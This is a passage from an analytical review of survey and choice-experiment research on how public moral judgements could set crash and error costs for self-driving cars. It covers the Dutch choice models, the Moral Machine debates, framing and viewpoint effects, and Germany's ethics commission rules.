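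Gros and colleagues analysed the choices with a multinomial logit model. Each action has a score V, which is the sum of the weights of its attribute levels plus a constant for its position in the task. The no-action option has only a constant. Choices also depend on things the researcher can't observe, which the model treats as random. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) explains that if this random part follows an extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing option i is

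P(i) = e^V(i) / Σ e^V(j), summed over all the options j

With two options, this is the formula Sütfeld and colleagues used for their driving simulator. In the Dutch experiment, the researchers fitted one model to the minor-harm tasks and another to the severe-harm tasks.

As in the simulator study, only differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to all the weights for one attribute has no effect as long as the constants compensate. In the minor-harm model, the four published weights for responsibility add up to −2.20, as do the weights for each of age, legality and environmental harm. The software seems to have set the overall level of the weights arbitrarily, so a single weight means little on its own. The table, calculated from the published weights, therefore shows how much worse each level is than a milder one.

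| Attribute | Change | Minor-harm tasks | Severe-harm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | No harm to minor injury | 1.12 | – |
| | Severe injury to death | – | 1.15 |
| Psychological harm | None to low distress | 0.21 | – |
| | None to moderate distress | 0.55 | – |
| | Moderate distress to severe trauma | 1.46 | 0.55 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full to partial | 0.11 | 1.40 |
| | Full to none (on a crosswalk) | 0.49 | 1.89 |
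| | Full to none (pushed) | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Victim's age | 80 or over to 50–70 | −0.19 | 0.33 |
| | 80 or over to 20–49 | 0.15 | 1.77 |
| | 80 or over to child | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| Car's action | Legal to minor infraction | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| | Legal to moderate infraction | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| | Legal to severe violation | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal to low | −0.02 | −0.49 |
| | Minimal to moderate | 0.20 | 0.41 |
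| | Minimal to high | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Gros and colleagues published one of the tasks, which makes it possible to work out the model's choice. Both actions cause a minor injury and low distress, so these cancel out. They differ as follows:

- **Action 1** harms someone over 80 who was pushed into the road. The car commits a minor infraction and causes high environmental damage. The cost is 0.68 + 0.60 + 0.66 = 1.94.
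- **Action 2** harms someone aged 20 to 49 who bears no responsibility. The car commits a severe violation, such as running a red light, but causes minimal environmental damage. The cost is 0.49 + 0.15 + 1.01 = 1.65.

The car takes action 2. The difference of 0.29 means that about 57% of participants who chose one of the two actions would be expected to prefer it, leaving aside the small effect of position. The car would choose action 1 if its environmental damage were moderate instead of high, because its cost would then be only 1.48. Yet 23% of participants said afterwards that a car should never take environmental harm into account.

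### How reliable the weights are

The severe-harm weights can lead to decisions that hardly anyone would defend. Suppose a car can either stay within the law and kill someone, or briefly enter a bus lane and severely injure the same person. The death adds 1.15 to the cost and the minor infraction adds 1.71, so the car kills the person to stay out of the bus lane. The participants probably didn't want this. All of them said physical harm should always count, while 21% said legality never should. The weights also make a minor infraction worse than a moderate one, and low environmental damage better than almost none.

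The small number of tasks is a likely cause. However many students take part, the 12 severe-harm tasks provide only 12 comparisons between two actions, and the table has 14 severe-harm differences to estimate. The remaining information has to come from the rare cases in which someone chose no action. The minor-harm model is only slightly better constrained, with 18 comparisons for 16 differences. Writing more tasks would solve this problem.

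Gros and colleagues found that many of the estimates were strongly correlated with one another. They suggest that this partly reflects how participants connect different moral concerns. A simpler explanation is that certain levels often appeared together in the tasks, which makes their effects hard to separate. They then reduced each model to about 14 parameters and tested how well these smaller models predicted choices. The article gives only the larger models' weights, so the accuracy figure for the smaller models doesn't apply to the weights in the table.

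To test the models, the researchers divided the answers into five parts, fitted the models to four and predicted the fifth, repeating this for each part. The models correctly predicted 63.8% of choices on average, and between 57.5% and 66.6% in individual rounds. Guessing would give 50%, because the test left out the answers in which people chose no action.

Because participants disagreed, no single set of weights could have come close to 100% accuracy. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, this score means that at most about 78% of participants chose the same action on the average task. The models were therefore about halfway between guessing and the best possible result for a rule that treats everyone alike.

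The test also seems to have used the same 30 tasks for fitting and prediction, because the researchers split the data by answer rather than by task. It shows that the models can predict other answers to tasks already used to fit them. A car would need weights that also work in situations the experiment didn't include.

Gros and colleagues describe the fit of the larger models as strong, with scores of 0.43 and 0.46. A model that gives all three options the same probability scores 0, but one based only on how rarely people chose no action would already score about 0.26.

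### The missing ratio between a minor injury and a death

The researchers never set a minor injury against a severe one, because they expected participants to avoid the severe injury regardless of the other attributes. This makes sense for studying legality or responsibility, which would otherwise have had almost no influence on the answers. But it leaves out how many times worse a death is than a minor injury, which a cost table needs.

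It is tempting to compare the 1.12 for a minor injury with the 1.15 for a death instead of a severe injury. However, the two numbers come from separate models. As Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) explains, an estimated weight combines the strength of a preference with a scale that is specific to the data. As with the Moral Machine voters, more consistent answers produce larger weights. The experiment also has no estimate for the step from a minor to a severe injury. Let g be the size of that step, and let k convert the severe-harm scale into the minor-harm scale. The ratio is then

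cost of a death / cost of a minor injury = (1.12 + g + 1.15k) / 1.12

The choices don't determine g or k, so the ratio could be 3 or 3 million. Differences in scale also complicate the researchers' conclusion that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake. But scale can't explain the whole pattern, because the weights for responsibility rise while the weight for severe trauma falls.

Gros and colleagues fill the gap with a rule in which the car first compares the harm groups of the two actions. It always chooses an action with minor or no harm over one with severe harm, and uses the weights only when both actions are in the same group. They based this rule on a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm dominated the other attributes.

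The rule in effect makes g infinite, which fails for the same reason as an infinite cost for overlooking a person. Every manoeuvre has at least a tiny chance of killing someone, so if any such chance counts, all manoeuvres belong in the severe group and the first step cannot distinguish between them. The alternative is a threshold, such as a 1% risk of death. The car would then commit any traffic violation to reduce the risk from 1.1% to 0.9%, but the rule would give no special priority to reducing it further to 0.1%. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds create grey zones and that someone would have to justify treating the two groups differently.

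Researchers could estimate how many times worse people consider a death than a minor injury by asking them to choose between a small risk of death and a minor injury that is certain to happen. If people are indifferent between the injury and a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and they multiply severity by probability, they consider a death 1,000 times as bad. A small risk of death is also less likely than a certain death to outweigh all the other attributes in people's choices.

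### Confusing combinations and consistency checks

Pilot participants were confused when a severe injury or death came with little or no psychological harm, so the researchers allowed only moderate distress or severe trauma in the severe-harm tasks. This made the scenes more believable, but it also left the table without severe-harm weights for the lower levels of psychological harm.

The change doesn't remove all the confusion. The example given for moderate distress is a temporary reluctance to use roads, which can't apply to someone who has died. The researchers' definition includes trauma to people close to the victim, so participants had to think of relatives in the fatal cases and perhaps of the victim in the others. Their answers may therefore measure different things in fatal and non-fatal cases.

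To detect careless answers, the researchers included an attention check and a task in which one action was better on every attribute, and these led them to remove two people's data. A model predicted 70.1% of the early choices and 69.1% of the late ones, so there is little sign that people became tired.

Other evidence of consistency is weaker. Gros and colleagues note that participants switched between options from one task to the next 56% of the time, which they take as a sign of engagement. But someone choosing at random between the two actions would also switch about half the time. The questionnaire included a repeated task, which would have been a better check, but the article doesn't report how often people gave the same answer twice. Some participants said they might answer differently another time.

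### Revising the weights

The researchers don't regard these weights as final. They propose a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop with four linked parts. Governance checks the rules against law and public expectations, design turns people's preferences into rules, development builds and tests the system, and operation provides experience of real use. Next, they plan to show people simulated decisions with the reasons for them and ask whether the decisions are acceptable.

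Such a test would probably expose the bus-lane problem, but it wouldn't show how to correct it. Either giving more weight to a death or giving less weight to an infraction would change that decision, but the two changes would affect other decisions differently. The researchers would need a series of related cases to find out which weight was wrong.

The weights would also need a larger sample before they could represent Dutch society. Of the participants, 80% were between 18 and 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car. Gros (2026) therefore presents the experiment, in the dissertation *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, as a demonstration that the method is feasible. Gros also concludes that immersive formats make people focus more on outcomes. If so, weights based on text may understate the importance of injuries. However, the ethicists in the study by Cecchini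 and colleagues paid less attention to outcomes in video than in text.

### Character, deed and consequence

Cecchini and colleagues designed their study to test the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which divides moral judgement into three parts. In traffic, these are the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver follows the rules, and what happens as a result. If people judged only by outcomes, the first two parts would not affect their ratings.

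Besides the ethicists, the researchers tested 146 university students without formal training in moral philosophy. The students watched 15 short scenes on a 360-degree screen. In one story, a driver must give way to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. In another, a man is driving his pregnant wife to hospital when a cow crosses the road. The students rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's conduct was to them personally and to society. The table shows how many points each positive feature added to the average rating.

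| Feature | Ethicists | Students, personal view | Students, society's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 2.39 | 3.27 | 2.83 |
| Following the rules | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| No collision | 1.05 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

For the students, following the rules mattered about as much as avoiding a minor collision, and the driver's character mattered far more than either. If the effects are additive, a kind driver who breaks a rule and has a collision scores 3.27 − 0.88 − 0.73 = 1.66 points more than a cruel driver who obeys the rules and arrives safely. Costs based only on outcomes would reverse this ranking. *Morality on the road*, an earlier test of the model with written stories, had predicted that rule-following would have the strongest effect.

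The stories partly explain why character was so important. The bad drivers included an abusive parent and a man who was violent towards animals, and Cecchini and colleagues accept that such strong cues may have overshadowed everything else. All the drivers were human, and the collisions were minor.

Character also matters less for choosing a manoeuvre than for judging a driver. A passenger's character is the same whether the car brakes or swerves, so it adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice. Rule-breaking can affect it, because one manoeuvre may be legal and another not. The students' ratings therefore support adding a cost for the action itself, as the Dutch experiment does. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car might also show something like character through its driving style, such as by accelerating gently or being courteous at junctions. A decision rule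 could include this by adding a cost for aggressive manoeuvres, even when they harm nobody.

The need for such costs is much more certain than their size. Rule-following had a small average effect among the ethicists, but the effect was positive in video and negative in text.

The cause of a death can also affect how much weight people give it. *Death by automation* (Huang, Van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) describes an earlier Dutch choice experiment in which people gave deaths from software faults in automated cars about four times the weight of deaths caused by conventional cars. This difference would not matter if every option risked the same kind of death, but it does matter in deciding whether the car should drive itself or hand control to a human.

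Asking people about their principles would not be a reliable way to set any of these costs. Students whose questionnaire answers favoured duties and rules rated the rule-breaking scenes slightly higher than the rule-following ones, by 0.39 points. Many participants in the Dutch experiment had doubts about using age, yet it had one of the largest weights in their choices in the severe-harm tasks.

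## Experiments that change only the question

The way researchers ask about a crash can change people's answers even when the crash stays the same. To measure this, researchers give different people different versions of a question, or give the same people several versions in turn. Some of the differences in answers are large enough to reverse a car's decision.

### An option to treat people equally

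Bigman and Gray tested whether participants in the Moral Machine appeared to prefer unequal treatment because it forced them to choose between groups. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each feature, such as age or gender. They required 1,129 of these people, chosen at random, to say which group the car should kill. The other 1,223 could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

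When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% asked for equal treatment when that was an option. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) report in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* that about 40% chose it on that question. It is hard to tell what those 40% wanted, because equal treatment could mean counting every life equally, which would normally lead to saving the larger group, or giving both groups the same chance.

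In their *Reply to* Bigman and Gray (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues point out that the third option left out the word "kill", which the other two used. They argue that offering a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate but sound less attractive.

Bigman and Gray's second study, with 843 Americans, gives this objection some support. Its third option was a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Compared with the first study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% of participants wanted the car to spare those who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

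The reply also presents unpublished Moral Machine data. After judging 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors adjusted sliders for the nine preferences and could choose the middle to ask for equal treatment. The middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, number of lives or legal crossing. Awad and colleagues found a clear conflict with the earlier choices only for social status. However, each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which probably pulled the answers towards those choices.

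In a third study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of victims, to make decisions, while the other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car. Because the second car used several personal features together, this doesn't show that people would reject a car that used age as its only personal feature.

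#### What equal treatment means for the car

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) replaced "treat equally" with one of three specific rules, because a car that ignores personal features still has to hit someone. The car would take no action, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of the 102 participants answered nine questions, which combined these rules with dilemmas about gender, status and age.

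Participants chose the impartial rule 76% of the time when it meant taking no action, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. The type of dilemma made a bigger difference. They chose an impartial rule 90% of the time in dilemmas about gender and 74% in those about status, but only 41% in those about age, where the other 59% of answers favoured the child.

A car that weighs risks would rarely need such a rule, because two people's risks are hardly ever exactly equal. If the costs were equal, the car would endanger whoever was less likely to die. But the wording of the third option could still affect the costs.

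Suppose that everyone who chose equal treatment gives a child's death and an elderly person's death a cost of 1 each, and that everyone else gives the child's death a cost of 2 and the elderly person's a cost of 1. The 2 is invented, and some in the second group may have favoured the elderly. The car has to take either a 20% risk of killing a child or a 30% risk of killing an elderly person. It protects the child only if the child's death costs more than 1.5 times as much as the elderly person's.

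| Third option | Chose it for age | Average cost of a child's death | The car endangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 77.3% | 1.23 | the child |
| Ignore personal features | 61.1% | 1.39 | the child |
| Inaction, random choice or alternation | 41.2% | 1.59 | the elderly person |
| None | – | 2 | the elderly person |

The first three rows come from different samples, so wording may not explain all of the change.

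#### A random choice among justified outcomes

An Australian survey also included a random option, which let the car choose at random among all the feasible and justified outcomes. Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, described six crashes, explained the legal position in each, and asked people for the most acceptable outcome. The random option was the most popular answer for five of the six. In the sixth, the car could avoid killing anyone by severely injuring a helmeted motorcyclist, and most people preferred that.

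When the random option was removed, respondents tended to protect people who had done nothing wrong, even when this meant more deaths. For example, they would not have the car kill a cyclist to save five pedestrians who were crossing illegally.

The paper doesn't report the number of respondents or the percentages, so the most popular answer may have had well under half the votes. Calling the outcomes "justified" may also have made the random option more attractive. Takaguchi and colleagues described a random setting more plainly, as a car that randomly saves either its occupants or the pedestrians. Fewer than 8% of people in Britain or Japan wanted to buy one. Rafiee's proposed policy uses random choice only when its other rules give no answer.

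### Viewpoint and time to think

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, collected more than 12,000 decisions in seven studies. In the first, they asked 807 Americans to choose between the life of one passenger and the life of one pedestrian. Participants imagined being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and had either five or 30 seconds to answer.

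People who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian 32.4% of the time, compared with 30.7% for observers and 22.8% for those who imagined being the pedestrian. The odds were 1.64 times as high from the passenger's viewpoint as from the pedestrian's (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.65). Time made a larger difference, with people sacrificing the pedestrian 36.5% of the time when they had 30 seconds and 21.5% when they had five. The odds ratio for five seconds relative to 30 was 0.44.

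Random mistakes can't explain this result. Time pressure made them more common in the Osnabrück driving simulator, but here they would have moved the hurried answers towards 50%, not away from it. However, the researchers excluded 198 people who answered too slowly for the short deadline or too quickly for the long one. This removed naturally slow people from the short-deadline group and naturally quick people from the long-deadline group, so the groups may have differed in more than their deadlines.

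The seventh study, in a Danish laboratory, avoided this problem by repeating any dilemma that a participant failed to answer in time. Each of the 128 participants made 84 decisions, 28 from each viewpoint. Time pressure had a smaller effect than before (odds ratio 0.71), but viewpoint had a larger one (odds ratio 2.87). Participants with plenty of time sacrificed the pedestrians in 57.9% of decisions as passengers, 49.6% as observers and 43.1% as pedestrians. Answering from all three viewpoints may have made it obvious what the study was about and encouraged people to change their answers.

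Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, gave each person only one viewpoint and still found a difference between people who imagined being passengers and people who imagined being pedestrians. They ran four experiments in Germany, with 325, 365, 312 and 388 people. The difference had an effect size, w, of 0.22 to 0.26, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 is medium. When the dilemma set ten people against one instead of one against one, the difference shrank by more than half in the two samples that the researchers recruited on campus and through online advertisements, but hardly shrank in the two samples from an online panel.

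Still, most people who imagined being the passenger would have sacrificed themselves to save several pedestrians. In a fifth experiment, the researchers checked whether people gave such answers only to look good. Respondents saw two statements, one sensitive and one harmless, such as having a birthday in November or December, and revealed only whether they agreed with exactly one of them. Nobody could tell what an individual thought, but the researchers could calculate the share of the whole group that agreed with the sensitive statement. They found no sign that people had exaggerated their willingness to sacrifice themselves.

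#### What the viewpoint does to the costs

The Danish results can be roughly converted into costs because the logarithms of the odds ratios add up in the statistical model, like the weights in a choice experiment. Going from one passenger to four multiplies the odds of sacrificing the pedestrians by 4.59. The logarithm of 4.59 is 1.52, or about 0.51 for each additional passenger. Each additional pedestrian has about the same effect in the opposite direction.

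Changing the viewpoint from pedestrian to passenger adds 1.05, the logarithm of 2.87. This change in instruction affected the answers about as much as putting two more people in the car. Compared with observers, participants who imagined themselves as passengers gave the passengers' side the equivalent of 1.3 extra lives, and those who imagined themselves as pedestrians gave the pedestrians' side 0.75.

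Suppose observers give a passenger's death and a pedestrian's death a cost of 1 each. The car must take either a 10% risk of killing its passenger or a different risk of killing a pedestrian. The last two columns show whom the car endangers.

| Viewpoint in the survey | Cost of passenger's death | Cost of pedestrian's death | Pedestrian's risk is 15% | Pedestrian's risk is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
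| Passenger | 2.3 | 1 | pedestrian | pedestrian |
| Observer | 1 | 1 | passenger | pedestrian |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 1.75 | passenger | passenger |

The calculation assumes that the extra cost shrinks in proportion to the risk, which the study didn't test. The published confidence intervals for the odds ratios are also too narrow, because the model appears to treat one person's 84 decisions as independent. Viewpoint also seemed to matter in Chan and colleagues' survey of labelling errors.

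#### Details of the picture

Small details in the drawings also affected people's answers. In a study of 302 people by Frank and colleagues, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back more than doubled the odds that respondents would sacrifice the pedestrian. The car drove itself in both versions, but the researchers think respondents held the person in the front seat partly responsible, as if that person were driving.

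In another study, 608 respondents were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who crossed on a red light than one on a crosswalk, with an odds ratio of 0.61. This surprised the researchers, who suspected that people had mistaken the pedestrian's red light for the car's. In the Danish study they drew separate lights for the car and the pedestrian, and the effect reversed, with an odds ratio of 3.63. Costs based on the first drawing would have given extra protection to people who cross on red, probably because of a misunderstanding.

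### Judging a car and buying one

People may also answer differently when asked which car is right and which car they want to own. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015; published in *Science* in 2016). In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

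In another study, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Those who imagined a relative in the car still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was only 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if this killed ten or twenty pedestrians.

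These answers contradict each other as costs. Suppose a car must kill either its two passengers or ten pedestrians. The moral judgement implies that a passenger's death costs less than five pedestrians' deaths, so the car would kill its passengers. The buying answer implies that a passenger's death costs more, so the car would kill the pedestrians.

However, someone can consistently believe that a rule is best for everyone and still want an exception for their own family. When 267 people divided 100 points among types of car, the self-sacrificing car received a median of 50 for morality and 50 as a car for others, but 33 as a car to buy. A law could rule out such exceptions, but it might put buyers off. In a survey of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the law didn't require it to minimise casualties and 21 if it did.

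Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, attribute the conflict to questions that describe only part of the situation. Someone who buys a self-driving car will also be a pedestrian at times. When the researchers made both positions clear, people's buying choices matched their moral judgements, and both favoured saving more lives.

Parts of a study's design other than the question can make a large difference to the results. When the car could save only one pedestrian, 23% of the people surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues approved of sacrificing the passenger. In the first study by Frank and colleagues, 69% of observers chose to sacrifice one passenger for one pedestrian. Both samples were American and online, but the studies differed in too many ways to identify what caused the gap.

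#### Chosen and mandatory settings in Britain and Japan

Takaguchi and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about cars that always save pedestrians, always save their occupants, or save the larger number of people. When asked which setting all cars should have, 55% of British respondents chose saving the most people, while 55% of Japanese respondents chose saving pedestrians. In each country, the most popular setting for all cars was also the most popular one to buy.

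Answers to the question about buying a car changed when respondents imagined a young relative. If the relative would often be in the car, support for saving the occupants rose from 23% to 57% in Britain and from 16% to 40% in Japan. If the relative would often be a pedestrian, support for saving pedestrians rose from 23% to 50% in Britain and from 57% to 74% in Japan.

A carmaker following the most popular British answer would therefore give every life equal weight, put occupants first or put pedestrians first, depending on one sentence in the question about a relative. With one occupant and three pedestrians at risk, the car would kill the pedestrians only if the question had placed the relative in the car.

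Respondents answered the question about a common setting last, after imagining a relative in both positions, and it reminded them that they might be in either position themselves. This may be one reason their answers about morality and about buying agreed more closely than those of the Americans in the earlier surveys.

The researchers also compared mandatory settings with a free choice. Before learning about the settings, 74% of British and 82% of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy a driverless car. Under the most popular single mandate in each country, the share fell to 47% in Britain, for saving occupants, and 60% in Japan, for saving pedestrians. But 77% of British and 79% of Japanese respondents said they were likely to buy under at least one of the three mandates.

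Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that letting buyers choose would sell the most driverless cars. It might also save the most lives if those cars crash much less often than human drivers do. However, they never directly asked people how likely they would be to buy one if every owner could choose. A mandate applies to everyone else's car too, so someone who would buy a car when all cars protect pedestrians might not buy one when other owners can put themselves first.

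In another part of the survey, people chose between cars with different settings and prices. For the average British respondent, replacing a car that saves the most people with one that saves pedestrians was as bad as a price rise of £10,700. For the average Japanese respondent, the same change was as good as a price cut of £4,180. The British figure is larger than the £8,000 gap between the cheapest and most expensive cars in the survey, so it depends heavily on the statistical model.

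### Whether any version is neutral

Asking people to judge as observers may not avoid taking sides, because their answers are not always in the middle between those of people who imagine being passengers and people who imagine being pedestrians. Across the online studies by Frank and colleagues, observers' answers differed from those of imagined pedestrians but not significantly from those of imagined passengers. Most of the participants often travelled by car, which may be why they thought like passengers by default. In two of the experiments by Mayer and colleagues, observers' answers did not differ significantly from those of imagined pedestrians when five or more pedestrians were at risk. In another, they did not differ significantly from those of imagined passengers when two or more passengers were at risk.

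Another approach, which comes from Rawls, is to hide the respondent's own position. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to self-driving cars by having people choose a rule without knowing whom it will favour.

The person who writes the question must still choose the respondent's odds of being each person at risk, and this choice can change the answer. Suppose one passenger and five pedestrians are at risk. If the respondent is equally likely to be any of the six, self-interest favours saving the pedestrians, because the respondent has a five-in-six chance of being one of them. If the question instead gives a 50% chance of being the passenger, self-interest favours neither side.

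No version of the question is completely neutral, but some are worse than others. The ambiguous traffic light was a mistake that a better drawing corrected. Differences between the viewpoints of passengers and pedestrians are harder to dismiss, because the two groups have different interests.

#### Several questions, an average or a range

Asking the question in several ways shows which costs are stable. Most people wanted the car to treat men and women equally whenever the researchers offered that answer, however they worded the question. From every viewpoint, people also gave more weight to larger groups. The relative cost of a child's death is much less stable.

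The average across versions depends on how many of each version are included. In the Danish example, the cost of a passenger's death is 2.3 times that of a pedestrian's from the passenger's viewpoint and 0.57 times from the pedestrian's. Averaging the exponents, as the cost-matrix survey appears to have done, gives a ratio of about 1.15. With two passenger versions and one pedestrian version, the ratio would be about 1.45. If the car had to choose between a 10% risk to the passenger and a 13% risk to the pedestrian, it would endanger the passenger with the first ratio and the pedestrian with the second. Averaging moral judgements with buying intentions makes even less sense, because they answer different questions.

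Researchers could instead report the whole range, from 0.57 to 2.3. With any cost in this range, the car protects the pedestrian when the pedestrian's risk is more than 2.3 times the passenger's, and protects the passenger when it is less than 0.57 times the passenger's. The choice of question affects the decision only between these limits.

Engineers could simulate many traffic situations with the costs at each end of the range and count how often the car's decisions differ. The wording of the survey matters little in practice if they rarely differ. If they often differ, asking more people the same questions won't show which value to use, and someone will have to choose one within the range.

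## Whether public judgements should set the costs

A survey can measure how bad people think each error or crash would be. Using the answers to set the costs in a car's decision rule also requires a reason to let public opinion decide them. Philosophers have challenged this use of public opinion, and official guidelines already rule out some of the costs that surveys produce.

### Whether a popular cost is a right one

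In a 2020 article, the philosopher John Harris called the Moral Machine a "useless" project. He argued that majorities can be wrong, and that asking people which lives a car should save is like asking whether they would prefer the world to be flat. He also objected that public morality develops slowly, through history, culture and experience, while the website collects quick and uninformed preferences.

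The comparison with a flat earth fits only some of the costs a car needs. The shape of the earth doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but the number of needless emergency stops worth accepting to avoid one missed pedestrian depends partly on how bad those stops are for the people in the car, who know something about that. Harris's point is more convincing about whether an executive's life matters more than a homeless person's, because a majority saying yes would be no reason to program a car that way.

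Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, reply that moral philosophers can be wrong too. They cite Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found no evidence that philosophical expertise makes people's moral judgements less sensitive to the order and framing of questions. The ethicists tested by Cecchini and colleagues likewise gave different ratings to the same story in text and on video. These findings are a good reason not to leave the matter to philosophers alone, but they don't show that the software should use a survey's average unchanged.

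Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who created the Moral Machine, agree in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that policy experts, not referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. But they argue that these experts need to know what the public wants. Public preferences can then break the tie when experts disagree, and experts who decide against the public can prepare for opposition and explain their reasons. The researchers add that the Moral Machine's answers are not sufficient on their own for programming cars.

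This defence avoids Harris's main objection by giving the public a smaller role, but it leaves open how an expert should turn public opinion into a number. The voting system Awad helped develop gives the public far more power, because the averaged answers directly determine the manoeuvre.

Another argument for asking people is based on consent. Chan and colleagues describe how the philosopher Jason Millar compares the dilemma of the child in front of the tunnel to medical decisions at the end of life. Millar argues that engineers shouldn't decide for the passenger, just as doctors shouldn't act without a patient's informed consent. This supports letting passengers accept a risk to themselves, but not letting them, or a majority of survey respondents, accept a risk on behalf of the child.

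### Minorities and manipulation

Chan and colleagues warn that following the majority could lead to systematic discrimination against vulnerable minorities. Paulo and colleagues imagine a population in which 70% of people are elderly and vote for cars to save the elderly. The make-up of a survey sample can unintentionally cause the same problem. Only 5% of respondents to Chan and colleagues' survey mainly cycled, so cyclists had little influence on how heavily the software penalises overlooking a cyclist.

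Constitutional democracies already have a partial solution. Paulo and colleagues point out that almost any majority preference can become law, but not one that violates fundamental rights. Lawmakers could similarly exclude weights for features such as gender or social status, then use public answers to set only the remaining costs. This would prevent open discrimination, but a majority of drivers could still set a high cost for needless braking, which would mainly protect their own comfort at the expense of pedestrians. Researchers could reveal such conflicts by separately publishing the costs chosen by drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, although someone would still have to choose between them.

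Organised groups could also give false answers to change the result, a possibility that Chan and colleagues mention but don't measure. Suppose honest respondents rate mistaking a person for road at 5.5 on the survey's slider and a false alarm at 4.0, close to the averages of the group that answered as outside road users. The software then reports a person instead of road once the probability of a person reaches about 3%. If 5% of respondents falsely rate mistaking a person for road at 0 and a false alarm at 6, the averages become 5.2 and 4.1, and the threshold rises to about 7%.

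A small group could therefore more than double the threshold. Researchers can make this much harder by inviting a random sample instead of letting anyone respond, and by using the median answer, which a few extreme responses hardly affect. So manipulation is a stronger objection to open online surveys than to using public judgement in general.

### Whether dilemmas are too rare to matter

The typical dilemma requires an unlikely series of events. The car drives too fast towards a crossing, its brakes fail, nothing else can stop it, and the pedestrians stay where they are. Awad and colleagues accept that such crashes will be extremely rare but argue that a single one could greatly damage public trust. They also see dilemmas as a simple model of how a car slightly shifts risk whenever it chooses its position between other road users. Over millions of miles, these small shifts affect who gets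 hurt.

Chan and colleagues give a more direct answer for perception, arguing that the software can't label an image without a decision rule and that every such rule contains costs, even if the car never meets a dilemma. Someone therefore has to set the confusion costs. But that doesn't justify asking which of two pedestrians should die, because a car can label both as people without ranking them.

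They then ask whether the choice of costs matters in practice. Decision rules using every group's costs missed fewer people than rules using equal costs, so the survey gives a good reason to reject equal costs but a weaker reason to prefer any particular group's answers.

Awad and colleagues also respond to the worry that publicity about dilemmas will frighten people away from a technology that could save lives. They checked whether people who had already seen such dilemmas felt differently about self-driving cars, and tested the effect of seeing one for the first time. They found no statistically detectable harm in either case. Some critics thought it was too early to regulate dilemmas. Awad and colleagues replied that collecting preferences takes years, so researchers should start before lawmakers need the results.

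### The German rules

The German ethics commission set out 20 rules in the transport ministry's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Three of them bear directly on costs:

- **Rule 7:** within the limits of what is technically feasible, the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
- **Rule 8:** a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, so programmers can't standardise it in a way that is beyond ethical question.
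- **Rule 9:** programmers may not offset victims against one another, but "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

Rule 9 also forbids distinctions by personal features. iMOVE Australia, in a summary of the report, lists age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

The two halves of rule 9 seem to contradict each other, since reducing the number of injuries can mean injuring one person to spare several. Chan and colleagues explain the difference by when the decision is made. Someone who programs a car in advance doesn't know who will be on the road, so a general rule doesn't sacrifice any particular person. The commission adds that such a rule should reduce the risk to every road user equally. The prohibition applies to a program designed to select which identifiable people to hit.

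#### A cost for "human"

A high cost for overlooking a person fits these rules well. Chan and colleagues suggest that engineers could implement rule 7 by assigning errors about people a much higher cost than other errors. Engineers would set the cost matrix long before any crash, so it counts as general programming. Using the single class "human" also keeps age and gender out of the decision.

The rules don't specify how high the cost should be. Under Rule 5, cars should pose "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users, but Chan and colleagues object that this wording ignores the trade-off. A car that never moved would pose the least risk. The commission's reason for allowing self-driving cars is that they could reduce injuries compared with human driving, but an overcautious car couldn't do this if people refused to use it. Survey answers could help to choose a cost that limits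 risk without making the car too cautious for people to use.

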